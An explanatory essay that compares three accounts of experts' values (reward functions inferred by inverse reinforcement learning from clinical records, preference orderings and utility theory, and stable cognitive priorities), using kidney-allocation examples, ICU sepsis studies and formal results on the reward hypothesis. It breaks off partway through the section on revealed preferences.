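# Reward functions, preferences and stable priorities as models of values in expert decisions

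## What are the three accounts of values, and what would each have to explain?

In the study of decision-making, a value is whatever in a decision-maker makes some outcomes or considerations count for more than others. Experts' decisions often show patterns that colleagues recognise, such as operating earlier than other surgeons or treating first offenders more leniently than other judges do. People explain these patterns by what the expert values. The three main accounts describe those values as a reward function that the expert maximises, a preference ordering over the options, or a stable set of cognitive priorities. The reward function comes mainly from artificial intelligence research, the preference ordering from economics, and the priorities from psychology.

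Researchers often adopt one of these accounts without saying so. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values. It reports that 79% of the papers neither defined nor described values. Preferences stood in for values in 82% of them, while 9% started from principles. The sample probably leans towards preferences, because it consists of works that cite four well-known papers, three of which have human preferences or human feedback in their titles. The study's readers also disagreed on whether a paper defined value in about a quarter of cases. Even allowing generously for both problems, most of this literature seems to take one account for granted.

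### The three accounts

If a doctor sends an elderly patient home rather than operating on his hip, each account describes the decision differently.

A reward function is a rule that gives a number to each state or action. On the reward account, the expert acts to maximize the sum of those numbers over time, usually with later numbers discounted. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), which is about learning tasks such as driving from demonstrations, Abbeel and Ng "think of the expert as trying to maximize a reward function" made up of known features of the situation. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring that function from observed behaviour. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says healthcare researchers commonly apply it to old treatment records, hoping to recover the objectives behind clinicians'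 choices. On this account, our doctor sends the patient home because surgery has the lower expected total after she weighs the risk of death and the months of recovery against the mobility he would gain.

A preference ranks one option above another, and observers infer it from choices or stated comparisons. The doctor, for example, prefers sending the patient home to operating, and operating to a trial drug. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, note that such a ranking can stand for a disposition to choose, a liking, or a considered judgement that one option is better overall. In each case, the ranking leaves out the reason. If the ranking is orderly enough, a utility function can represent it by assigning higher numbers to preferred options. The numbers summarise the ranking, and using them doesn't require assuming that the doctor computes them.

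A cognitive priority is a lasting disposition to attend to one consideration, or put it first, across many situations. The psychologist Schwartz (2022) writes that values in general reach beyond particular actions and situations, and that each person ranks them by importance. He adds that they rarely enter awareness in everyday decisions until two of them conflict. Yuan (2026), in *Modelling Expert Cognition Beyond Behaviour*, applies this idea to experts in the Expert Identity Cognition Model (EICM), where values are "relatively stable cognitive priorities" and explicitly neither reward functions nor static preferences. On this account, the doctor first asks whether the patient will still be able to look after himself, as she does with every patient, and surgery puts that at risk.

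Several researchers combine the three accounts. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives each value a function that measures how far an option promotes it, which produces a separate ranking of the options for each value. The agent's value system then merges these measures according to how much each value matters to that agent. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a similar sequence called "Evaluate, Commensurate, then Decide". A person first judges the options separately under concepts such as health or honesty. The person then weighs those judgements against each other as far as possible, which yields a preference ordering that may have gaps, and finally acts on that ordering. For example, a doctor might rank treatments by survival and again by comfort, give survival priority, and therefore prefer surgery. A modeller could then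 assign each treatment a number.

Some definitions combine accounts. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026), for example, defines values as "systematic preferences", which takes ranking from the preference account and persistence from the stable-priorities account. So the disagreement is mostly about which of the three is basic and which ones follow from it. This matters in practice when a new kind of case arrives, because a modeller has to carry something over from the old cases, and the accounts differ on what that should be.

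### Four kinds of consistent judgement

Observers usually credit an expert with values because the expert's decisions look consistent. But "consistent" covers at least four different things:

- Repeat consistency is giving the same answer when the same case comes back. A teacher who marks an essay in March, forgets it, and gives it the same mark in May has it.
- Coherence is making choices that fit a single ordering. A diner who takes soup over salad and salad over fish, and then takes fish over soup, lacks it, because the choices run in a circle.
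- Cross-context stability means that the same considerations keep the same rank when the situation changes. Someone who puts price before comfort when buying shoes, booking a flight and renting a flat shows it.
- Agreement between experts is different experts giving the same answer to the same case, as when two driving examiners watch one test and both pass the candidate.

A person can have one of these and lack another. The diner might make the same circle of choices every evening for a year, which shows repeat consistency without coherence. A hospital doctor might put safety first on the ward and cost first on the purchasing committee, so that her priorities are coherent in each setting but not stable across them. Another doctor might put survival first everywhere and still give different answers to the same close case in different weeks, because her estimate of the patient's chances changed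 slightly. Two examiners may agree only because they learned from the same bad handbook.

Data also show that people can be consistent in their own answers while disagreeing with each other. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked members of the public which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of their two studies, 82 people took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks and saw six of the pairs repeatedly, with the layout shuffled. On one contested pair, answers split 53% to 47% across the group, yet the average participant gave his or her own more frequent answer 86% of the time. That measure cannot fall below 50%, so 86% is less impressive than it sounds. On the easy pairs, the majority share and average consistency were both about 99% or higher. Most participants had a fairly settled answer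 on the contested pair, although the near-even split alone could have been mistaken for guessing.

People can change an answer because they slipped or because they now decide differently. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a similar study with just over 400 people, who changed their answer to a repeated pair between 6% and 20% of the time on average, and more often when the pair involved many trade-offs. The researchers also fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session. The models agreed less when the sessions were further apart, which suggests that some participants were changing how they decided as well as slipping now and then. Some seemed to drop considerations over time, while others just looked noisy. The participants were lay people answering about invented patients, so the rates do not transfer to transplant doctors,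 though experts also contradict themselves.

The accounts lean on different kinds of consistency, and each leaves its supporters with something to explain:

- Someone who holds the reward account expects coherence, since choices that maximise a single total cannot run in a circle. Lapses then need a separate explanation, such as random error or some cost that the model left out.
- On the preference account, coherence is what makes a utility function possible in the first place. The harder thing to explain is how a ranking of familiar options extends to an unfamiliar one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues press this point: without the reasons behind someone's preferences, a modeller is unlikely to extend them in a way that person would endorse.
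- The priority account puts cross-context stability at the centre. Its defenders have to find the priorities by some route other than the decisions they are supposed to explain, or the explanation goes in a circle. They also have to say what happens when a strong showing on a lesser consideration competes with a weak showing on the leading one.

None of the three accounts by itself predicts that experts will agree. Two doctors could each be perfectly consistent while maximising different rewards, holding different preferences or having different priorities.

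### Why experts make a good test

A radiologist reads thousands of scans and a judge sentences hundreds of offenders, whereas most people buy a house only a few times in their lives. A researcher can therefore compare an expert's decisions on cases that differ in only one or two respects, and can sometimes repeat an old case without telling the expert.

Experts are also often poor at stating their own rules, so asking them is not enough. *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* cites earlier research in which medical experts, describing a procedure to novices, typically left out about 70% of the analytical and critical decisions it required. Structured interviewing recovers some of what experts leave out. Surgeons prompted with cognitive task analysis, a method for drawing out the knowledge behind a skilled task, described 22% more steps on average than surgeons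 teaching unprompted. Heylighen thinks that most values are implicit, and that people who rely on them without noticing cannot write them down completely. If he is right, an expert's stated values are useful but incomplete evidence.

AI companies are now buying expert judgement in bulk, and what they should collect from experts depends a good deal on which account of values is right. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) describes Mercor, a start-up that sells training data to AI companies and pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, says recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour and condensed matter physicists $170 an hour. Becker's *The health system-affiliated physicians advising OpenAI* reports that 260 physicians helped OpenAI develop its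 ChatGPT Health service, and that many of them also worked on HealthBench, the company's test of how its models handle healthcare tasks.

### Prediction, psychology and what AI should serve

People arguing about the three accounts tend to treat three questions as one: what predicts an expert's decisions, what goes on in the expert's head, and what an AI system should serve. A good answer to one of these can be a poor answer to the others.

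*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* contains an example of how a model can predict most decisions without describing how people make them. Suppose that the right treatment depends on blood pressure. Doctors choose treatment A when the pressure is low, as it is in a quarter of patients, and treatment B when it is high. The doctors can see the reading, but the dataset omits it. A researcher who runs conventional inverse reinforcement learning on this dataset may conclude that B has the higher reward and that a quarter of the doctors are acting sub-optimally. A model that always predicts B would be right three-quarters of the time but would misdescribe how every doctor decides.

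Conversely, one set of choices can fit several ways of thinking. In the interviews behind *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), some participants handled difficult kidney cases by adding up points for each patient, and others went by one prominent feature. People using these different methods may well pick the same patient. Some interviewees changed their view of whether a feature mattered while they were explaining it, which makes it doubtful that they had a finished ranking beforehand.

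Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) describes two aims for the method. A machine might use it to acquire skilled behaviour from a demonstrator, or a scientist might use it to find out what reward a natural system is optimising. A learner that drives well has met the first aim, but its success is only weak evidence that the human driver was adding up rewards. Likewise, evidence that doctors do not calculate sums does not show that a reward function predicts their decisions badly.

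Better data about doctors cannot alone settle what an AI system ought to serve. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) contrasts two ways of reading a case in which a clinician departs from a system's recommendation. Earlier work on learning treatment policies took the departure as evidence of the clinician's error, while *Learning from Disagreement* proposes to treat it as a lesson for the system. The two readings differ in whose judgement the designers want the system to follow, and designers might reasonably want neither. A doctor whose leading priority is to avoid lawsuits could be perfectly predictable, and a psychologist could describe her thinking correctly, without anyone wanting a system that decides as she does. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems follow standards suited to their social role, negotiated by the people affected, rather than anyone's existing preferences.

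For InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model, human annotators considered whether answers were helpful, honest and harmless, and the developers merged their feedback into a single reward signal. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) objects that this method treats a deep moral commitment and a passing taste alike.

### Three patients and one kidney

A small numerical example lets us compare the accounts. Keswani and colleagues described each of their kidney patients by eight features, among them dependent children, drinks per day before diagnosis and the chance of rejection. The example needs only two of the eight, the life years a patient would gain from the transplant and the years the patient has already waited. Three patients need the same kidney and differ only in these two features.

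| Patient | Life years gained | Years waited |
|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 1 |
| R | 8 | 3 |
| Q | 6 | 5 |

Of the three patients, P would gain the most life years and has waited the shortest time, Q would gain the fewest and has waited the longest, and R is exactly halfway between them on both measures. Choosing R over P, or Q over R, gives up two life years to favor a patient who has waited two years longer. The doctor may have to choose among all three patients, or between any two if the third drops out.

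## What does it mean to say that an expert's values are a reward function?

On the reward account, a doctor choosing among the three kidney patients acts as if she scored each one and picked the highest score. Suppose every life year gained earns a patient *a* points and every year of waiting earns *b* points. She picks P if *a* is larger than *b*, and Q if *b* is larger. R can tie with the other two but can never score highest alone, because R lies halfway between them. A doctor who regularly picked R would need a more complicated reward function, perhaps one in which each further year of waiting counts for less than the one before.

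Unlike that decision, most clinical work takes more than one step. A drug given tonight changes the patient's condition tomorrow, which changes the choices the doctor then has. To handle this, the reward account uses mathematics from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can.

### States, actions and discounted return

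The standard description of such a problem is a Markov decision process. Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, set out its parts for medicine:

- The states are the conditions in which the doctor may find the patient, such as a combination of blood pressure, heart rate and laboratory results.
- The actions are the treatments open to her, including doing nothing.
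- The transition probabilities give the chance that an action in one state leads to each possible next state.
- The reward function is written *r*.
- The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that arrive later.

"Markov" means that the present state and action contain everything relevant to predicting what comes next. If an allergic reaction last week still matters, the modeller must include it in today's state.

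The discounted return is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where γ is the discount factor. A reward twenty steps away keeps about 82% of its weight if γ is 0.99, but about 12% if γ is 0.9.

A policy is a rule for what to do in each state. To compare actions, modellers use a quantity called Q: the reward for taking an action now, plus the discounted return the doctor can expect if she acts as well as possible afterwards. In symbols,

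Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (the expected value, over possible next states, of the highest Q available there).

An optimal policy always takes the action with the highest Q.

The reward function describes what a doctor values, and the transition probabilities describe how she thinks the world works. Because the two are separate, a modeller can keep her reward function when a new drug arrives, put in the drug's effects, and calculate what she should do with it. The modeller could not calculate this from a list of her past decisions.

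### Working backwards from decisions

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the decisions and looks for the reward. It usually goes like this:

1. The researcher sorts the records into states and actions, and estimates how often each action leads to each next state.
2. He assumes that the experts chose nearly optimally. In a common version, the chance that an expert takes an action is proportional to exp(β·Q). Here exp is the exponential function, and β is a number, zero or higher, that sets how reliably the expert picks the better option.
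3. He tries a reward function, works out the Q-values that follow from it, and calculates how probable they make the decisions in the records. He then adjusts the reward function to make those decisions more probable, and repeats.
4. He checks how well the result predicts decisions that he left out of the fitting.

Riachi and colleagues describe a Bayesian variant, which gives a probability for each candidate reward function as well as a best guess.

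A small example shows what the method can extract. Suppose that treating a patient costs 1 now, in side effects, and brings a benefit worth 5 at the next step with probability 0.8. Waiting costs nothing and brings the same benefit with probability 0.4. The discount factor is 0.9, and nothing else follows. Then:

Q(treat) = −1 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 5 = 2.6

Q(wait) = 0.9 × 0.4 × 5 = 1.8

Treating is better by 0.8. How often the doctor actually treats depends on β, and so does her repeat consistency.

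| β | Chance of treating | Chance of the same answer twice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 69% | 57% |
| 2 | 83% | 72% |
| 5 | 98% | 96% |

The researcher works in the opposite direction, from the doctor's decisions to the cost *c* that she attaches to treatment. If he assumes that her decisions are optimal, he can infer from "treat" only that 3.6 − *c* exceeds 1.8, so *c* is below 1.8. It could be 1, zero or even negative, and a negative cost would mean that she likes prescribing for its own sake. More varied cases would narrow the range. For example, if she waits when the treatment's chance of success drops to 0.6, *c* must be above 0.9.

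With β in the model, the researcher can infer how close the two options are for a doctor who treats 69% of such patients, though not for one who always treats. But the percentage depends only on β multiplied by the gap between the options. A β of 1 with a cost of 1 gives 69%, and so does a β of 2 with a cost of 1.4, so the researcher usually has to assume a value for either β or the cost.

### How much β can absorb

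β is the only part of this model that represents lapses, and it represents one kind of lapse. On this model doctors err at random, and they err more often when the options are close in value. Some real mistakes are probably like that. A doctor who is reliable in the morning and erratic at three in the morning is not, and the model gives her a single β somewhere in between.

Systematic mistakes cause more trouble, because fitting a reward function can make them look like values. Suppose our doctor wrongly believes that the treatment works 90% of the time instead of 80%. Her own Q for treating is then 3.05, and with β at 1 she treats about 78% of patients. A researcher who assumes that she knows the true figure will explain the extra treatments by a lower cost, 0.55 instead of 1, and wrongly conclude that she minds side effects about half as much as she does. Similarly, a doctor who always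 forgets to check kidney function will seem not to care about kidneys.

### What clinicians' records have yielded

Intensive care suits the method because its records track patients' measurements and treatments through the day. In *Truly Batch Apprenticeship Learning with Deep Successor Features*, Lee, Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez (2019) asked what doctors aim for when they give vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, to patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They used the records of 17,898 patients, with 46 measurements every four hours, and sorted the doses into five levels. Their method looks for a reward function under which the doctors' own course of treatment scores higher than the alternatives by a clear margin, and it has no β.

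The reward function they found favoured a high dose over none when blood pressure or the platelet count was low, or when the heart rate was high. Clinical experts thought this sensible. For patients not used in the fitting, the policy derived from it picked the same dose level as the doctors 79% of the time, compared with 39% and 36% for two older methods.

That result is less impressive than it looks, because a neural network in the same study that simply copied the doctors, with no reward function, matched them 80% of the time. Lee and colleagues also used this copy as the starting point for their search, which failed to converge without it. They never claimed that the reward function would predict doses better, since their aim was to explain them. But it explains rather little, because a reward for giving high doses when blood pressure is low comes close to restating what the doctors do.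 It would be more informative to learn how the doctors weigh survival against, for example, damage from the drug.

In *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care*, Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues (2024) instead attached rewards to patients' conditions, which comes closer to a statement of aims. They also tried to find decisions that fell short of those aims. The data covered 4,488 patients with low blood pressure and 6,224 with sepsis, all from one Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019. For each illness, a clustering program grouped the patients' measurements into 200 states. Doctors could take four actions for low blood pressure and five for sepsis, including antibiotics and ventilation.

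The researchers gave each state a reward between −1 and 1, using maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning. This makes a course of treatment more probable the more reward it collects, and otherwise assumes as little as possible about how doctors choose. They then went through three further steps:

1. For each decision, they calculated how much expected reward the doctor had given up compared with the best available action.
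2. They scored each patient's whole course of treatment by the average shortfall.
3. They discarded the worst-scoring half and fitted the reward function again to the rest.

For low blood pressure, the inferred rewards make medical sense. In the 25 states with the highest rewards, patients were almost fully alert and their lactate, which rises when tissues lack oxygen, was about 2 millimoles per litre. In the 25 states with the lowest rewards, lactate averaged about 4.5, and a liver enzyme that rises with organ damage was four times as high. In the second fit, the lowest-reward states were closer to organ failure, and the enzyme's average rose from 858 to 2,067 units per litre. When the researchers discarded a random half instead, the average barely changed, so the scoring had picked out something systematic. The rewards for sepsis were less stable and varied a lot between the two fits.

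The researchers called the discarded treatment "suboptimal", but they measured how far it was from what most doctors in the data did. That distance was unrelated to whether patients died in hospital, in either illness. Bovenzi and colleagues reply that death is a crude measure, and that length of stay or a return to normal vital signs might show a link. They could be right, but for now a flagged decision is unusual, and the study gives little reason to think it is bad. A careful doctor with minority views would end up in the discarded half alongside a careless one. So could a doctor who acted on something the dataset omits, such as the missing blood pressure reading in the earlier example.

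They also asked which patients would gain most if every doctor followed the consensus. The gains differed by race and marital status among patients with low blood pressure, but did not differ significantly between groups with sepsis. Their introduction contradicts these results by saying that the gains were uneven among sepsis patients. Black patients with low blood pressure stood to gain more than White patients, by about 0.01 on the reward scale. This difference is statistically significant but very small, and it is hard to say what it means for health. The researchers suggest that there is less room for bias in treating sepsis because its guidelines are clearer.

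In *Identifying Differential Patient Care Through Inverse Intent Inference*, Jeong, Nayak and colleagues (2024) set out to compare how doctors treat different groups of sepsis patients. They planned to fit a policy to one group, apply it to another, and look for differences from the care the second group received. Their data covered 9,306 intensive care stays from the same Boston hospital and 54,594 patients from a network of twelve hospitals. They write that in sepsis "the reward function is unknown and involves tradeoffs between competing outcomes", so they used death and dangerously high or low blood pressure as a stand-in. This means the researchers assumed part of what doctors value, which is common in this field and easy to overlook.

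A study by Yu and colleagues, which Riachi and colleagues review, gives the best idea of how far to trust an inferred reward. The study looked at when to take patients off a ventilator and how much to sedate them. Its reward function had seven weights, covering abnormal vital signs, hours on the ventilator, and successful or failed removal of the breathing tube. The researchers inferred the weights from doctors' decisions and, for comparison, also set all seven equal.

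| Reward weights | Agreement on ventilation | Agreement on sedation |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred from doctors' decisions | 99.6% | 54.2% |
| All equal | 99.7% | 53.5% |

The two sets of weights were very different, yet they matched the doctors about equally well. Three randomly chosen sets did much worse. Riachi and colleagues suspect that it hardly matters whether the reward function penalises unstable vital signs or hours on the ventilator, because a failed removal leads to both. The inferred weights therefore do not reliably show the doctors' priorities. Even in theory, many reward functions lead to the same behaviour.

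Reward functions may still differ between experts in a meaningful way. Riachi and colleagues suggest that a clinician who treats early may put more weight on prevention, and that one who orders many tests may be more averse to risk. Fitting a separate reward function to each doctor might reveal such differences. But the studies by Lee and Bovenzi pooled the decisions of many doctors, so they describe a hospital's habits better than any individual's values.

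Someone also has to define the states. In the Boston study a clustering program did this, but doctors have their own ways of dividing up cases. The philosopher Aronowitz (2024) argues in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* that some of a person's values lie in such divisions. She imagines Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and is now an atheist. Masha no longer cares about the dietary laws, but when she plans lunch she still asks herself whether to have meat or dairy. Similarly, a doctor who sorts patients by whether they can go home has arguably shown some of what she values before she gives any outcome a number. A researcher who imposes 200 states of his own has no way to detect that part of her values.

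### Which goals can a reward function express?

So far we have assumed that an expert's goals can be expressed as a reward function. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed in his reward hypothesis that they always can be, because everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal received over time.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly what has to be true for the hypothesis to hold. They treat a goal as a ranking of histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. The ranking also covers gambles, such as an even chance of one history or another. They proved that a reward function can represent the ranking if and only if it meets five conditions:

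- Completeness: the ranking compares any two prospects, even if only to call them equal. A judge who finds that mercy and deterrence simply can't be compared breaks this condition.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if A is better than B, then a gamble between A and some third prospect is better than the same gamble with B in A's place.
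- Continuity: if A is better than B and B better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. A doctor who would accept no risk of death whatever, however tiny, to relieve a patient's pain breaks this one.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same event in front of two possible futures multiplies the strength of the preference between them by some factor from 0 to 1, which depends only on the event. The event can weaken the preference or wipe it out, but can't reverse it.

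The first four are the classic conditions that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave for expected utility. On their own they already guarantee a reward of a sort, but one that may depend on everything that has happened so far. The fifth condition is new, and it makes possible a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step. When all five hold, the worth of a history that begins with event *t* and continues with *h* is

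u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h).

The discount γ(t) can vary from event to event, which makes this more flexible than the fixed discount in most applied work.

Some ordinary professional goals fail these conditions. Suppose a hospital wants to save as many patients as possible while keeping the average risk of serious bleeding at or below 10%. Plan A saves 80% of patients with a 10% bleeding risk, and plan B saves 90% with a 15% risk. The hospital has to prefer A, since B breaks the limit. Now suppose that, whichever plan it chooses, half the patients instead get plan C, which saves 70% with no bleeding. A with C saves 75% of patients and B with C saves 80%, both within the limit, so the hospital prefers B with C. Independence forbids this reversal, because the same change was made to both options. Bowling and colleagues show that goals with limits of this kind can break independence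 and continuity, and conclude that they don't count as goals in their sense. One could equally conclude that the hospital's goal is reasonable and that a reward function is the wrong tool for it.

In an earlier paper, *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that a designer who knows which policies are acceptable cannot always find a Markov reward that makes exactly those policies best. One of their counterexamples is the instruction to keep moving in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is. In another, an agent with two states and two actions must use a different action in each state.

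A reward function that depends only on the current case and sentence can't represent a judge's preference for treating like cases alike. Suppose she hears two similar cases, one after the other, and can be lenient or strict in each. She would accept lenient–lenient or strict–strict, but not a mixture. Between them, the two consistent policies contain one lenient and one strict sentence for each case, and so do the two mixed policies. Both pairs therefore have the same total reward, so the consistent policies can't both have a higher total reward than the mixed ones.

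This is awkward for an account of expert values, because many experts value consistency across cases. If the modeller includes the first sentence in the state in which the judge hears the second case, it is easy to write a reward for matching it. Bowling and colleagues trace the failure to their fifth condition and note that follow-up work by Abel and others fixes it in this way. With two cases, this adds little to the state. But for a judge with twenty years of sentences behind her, the state has to include some summary of her whole career, and the modeller has to guess which parts of it she has in mind.

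Abel and colleagues also describe a failure with a different cause: a designer may care what an agent would do in a situation that never comes up. No reward function can capture this, because the agent's total reward is the same whatever it would have done there. Bowling and colleagues don't consider this a limitation, because they take a goal to be about what actually happens. Whether that is good enough depends on what we mean by "values". Most people would count a doctor's readiness to refuse an illegal order among her values, even if nobody ever gives her one.

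These failures are fairly common, at least in small artificial problems. When Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies, a Markov reward could express only some of the sets in nearly every setting they tried, and fewer when the policies in a set differed more from each other. They also give a fast algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or shows that none exists. More importantly for experts, they prove that a goal can be expressible in each of several environments without any single reward function working in all of them. If a doctor's goal is like this, a modeller who fits her reward function on the ward may not be able to use it in the clinic, even though her goal has stayed the same.

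*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) goes beyond single counterexamples and gives exact conditions for three families of tasks: those with several objectives, those sensitive to risk, and "modal" tasks, which concern what could happen as well as what does. Risk-sensitive tasks are probably the most relevant to experts. A surgeon who wants steady results may become more cautious after a lucky success and bolder after a setback, because she is trying to keep her overall record within a narrow range. Her best action then depends on that record, so the modeller again has to include it in the state.

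A more familiar objection is that people's choices often break the classical conditions, as decades of work by Daniel Kahneman, Amos Tversky and others showed. Bowling and colleagues answer that their theorem is about goals, and a person can have an orderly goal and pursue it badly. This seems correct, but it limits the theorem's use in inverse reinforcement learning. A researcher who infers a doctor's goal from decisions has to assume that the goal meets the five conditions and that the doctor's mistakes look like the random slips that β describes. The theorem gives no evidence that either assumption is true of any actual doctor.

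### Reward as evidence about values

So far, reward has been a tool for modelling an expert's decisions. People also feel something like reward, for example when an operation goes well or a patient thanks them. The obvious connection is that these feelings are the reward, and are what the expert ultimately wants. On a rival view, the feelings are evidence about what she values.

The philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, gives a full statement of the rival view. He starts from a puzzle. In reinforcement learning, reward does two jobs: it is the signal from which the agent learns, and it is the thing the agent tries to maximise. In people, he argues, no single thing does both jobs well:

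- Inborn signals, such as those triggered by food or pain, are simple enough to learn from. But if people were maximising those signals, science and love would be mere means to them, and the best possible life would consist of pressing a button that set them off.
- Goals that people acquire, such as proving a theorem or seeing their children flourish, are more plausible things to aim at. But people have to learn these goals somehow, and learning seems to require something to aim at already.

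His solution is to treat reward signals as evidence about a hidden quantity, which he calls basic value and which the mind tries to estimate and maximise. He compares this with seeing a tree, where we perceive how far away it is, using the light on the retina as evidence. Reasoning can change the estimate too, as when someone wants a doughnut, reads that it contains 600 calories, and wants it less. On this view the button has little appeal, since pressing it would only produce misleading evidence.

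The idea fits familiar facts about professional life. A young emergency doctor may find dramatic procedures thrilling and routine prevention dull, then decide years later that prevention was the more valuable part of her work. If the thrill was her value, her values changed, but on the evidential reading she may have learned that the thrill was a poor guide.

De Font-Reaulx considers two objections. The first is that his view is no longer reinforcement learning. He replies that it is a more general version, in which an unknown parameter fixes basic value and each reward signal is evidence about it. Ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case in which the same number is both the signal and the target. The second objection is that the view seems to require real values in the world for people to discover. He denies this because, on his view, basic value is whatever plays a certain role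 in a person's mind. His example is Kurt, who tries to be as holy as he can. We can explain everything Kurt does even if nothing in the world is holy.

The second reply doesn't explain what makes a reward signal misleading if there need be nothing behind the signals. *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, an essay in the same spirit, compares reward signals to a screen through which we see our values. Its title suggests an answer, since people can learn a good deal about Harry Potter although he doesn't exist. But if two editions of a novel differ, there is no real boy to show which is right. Two doctors with the same feelings might likewise disagree about whether the thrill of surgery reveals what matters to them or distorts it, and further feelings might never settle the question. In that case, saying that a doctor "learned" what she valued may add little to saying that she changed.

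Learning can also go wrong even if the theory is right. De Font-Reaulx shows that a person's estimates approach basic value if the signals are right on average, but may not if the signals are systematically misleading. His example is someone whose basic value is healthy eating but whose signals respond to sugar. A surgeon's signals can mislead in a similar way, because the surgeon hears a patient's thanks within days but may never hear about a complication that another hospital treats two years later.

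On the evidential reading, a reward function fitted to a doctor's decisions captures at most her current estimate of what matters. A function fitted to her decisions in her first year of practice could predict those in her tenth badly, even if she has been trying to get the same thing right all along.

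## What does it mean to say that an expert's values are preferences?

On the preference account, our transplant doctor's values are a ranking of the three patients, such as P over R and R over Q. A modeller starts with the doctor's comparisons and can assign numbers to the patients only if those comparisons are consistent enough, whereas the reward account starts with numbers and derives the doctor's choices from them.

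### From a ranking to a number

Decision theorists usually start from one relation, "at least as good as", in the doctor's own judgement. If P is at least as good as R but R is not at least as good as P, she prefers P. If each is at least as good as the other, she is indifferent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains that a utility function can represent her ranking of a finite set of options if and only if the ranking is complete and transitive, two of the conditions listed earlier. Completeness means that she can compare any two patients.

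Such a function is "ordinal", meaning that only the order of the numbers matters. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 represent the doctor's ranking of P, R and Q, and so do 100, 7 and −4. But ordinal scores don't help with risky decisions, and most medical decisions are risky. Suppose one gamble gives an even chance of outcomes scored 2 and 4, and another gives an even chance of outcomes scored 0 and 5. The first has the higher average score, 3 compared with 2.5. If we raise the 5 to 10, the four outcomes stay in the same order, but the second gamble now has the higher average, 5 compared with 3.

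Frank Ramsey, and later von Neumann and Morgenstern, used gambles to measure the distances between options. Suppose the hospital could draw lots between P and Q. We ask the doctor what chance of winning P would need for the draw to be, in her view, exactly as good as giving the kidney to R. If she answers three-quarters, R lies three-quarters of the way up from Q to P. We can score Q at 0 and P at 1, which puts R at 0.75, or score Q at 8.5 and P at 10.5, which puts R at 10. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are in Celsius and Fahrenheit, but the relative sizes of the gaps stay the same whichever scale we use.

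The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem covers all such gambles. A gamble's expected utility is the sum of each possible outcome's probability times its utility. If and only if the doctor's preferences are complete, transitive, continuous and independent, there is a set of utilities for which she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility.

People most famously break independence, the condition that the hospital's limit on bleeding broke earlier. In the 1950s the economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices that tests it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version with these prizes:

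- In the first choice, people can have $2,400 for certain, or a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing.
- In the second, they can have a 34% chance of $2,400 or a 33% chance of $2,500.

Many people take the certain $2,400 in the first choice and the 33% chance of $2,500 in the second. If winning nothing has a utility of zero, the first answer implies that 0.34 × u($2,400) is greater than 0.33 × u($2,500). The second implies the opposite, so no utility function fits both.

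Similarly, a transplant doctor may think that two patients have equal claims and prefer tossing a coin to picking one, because a coin is fairer. The independence axiom rules this out, since it requires a coin toss between two equally good options to be exactly as good as either. One repair, in the spirit of the philosopher John Broome, is to describe the outcomes more fully, so that "P gets the kidney after a fair draw" differs from "P gets it because the doctor picked P". This makes the doctor's preference consistent with the axiom, but a modeller who may redescribe outcomes freely can fit almost any behaviour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who buys ten apples and then two oranges. A sensible utility function that scores apples above oranges fits these purchases no better than a degenerate one that gives a score of 1 to exactly that sequence.

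The theorem derives the numbers from preferences, so on this account it is a mistake to say that the doctor chooses P because P has a utility of 10.5. The numbers also don't show how strongly she feels compared with a colleague. Two doctors could have identical preferences, even over gambles, while one finds the choice agonising and the other finds it mildly interesting. We can still compare the rates at which they trade one consideration for another, such as how many years of waiting make up for one lost life year.

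### Reading preferences off choices

Economists have often taken preferences directly from behaviour. On revealed preference theory, a doctor's preference for P over Q is just a pattern in her choices. Her preferences are then automatically complete, because she has to give the kidney to someone.

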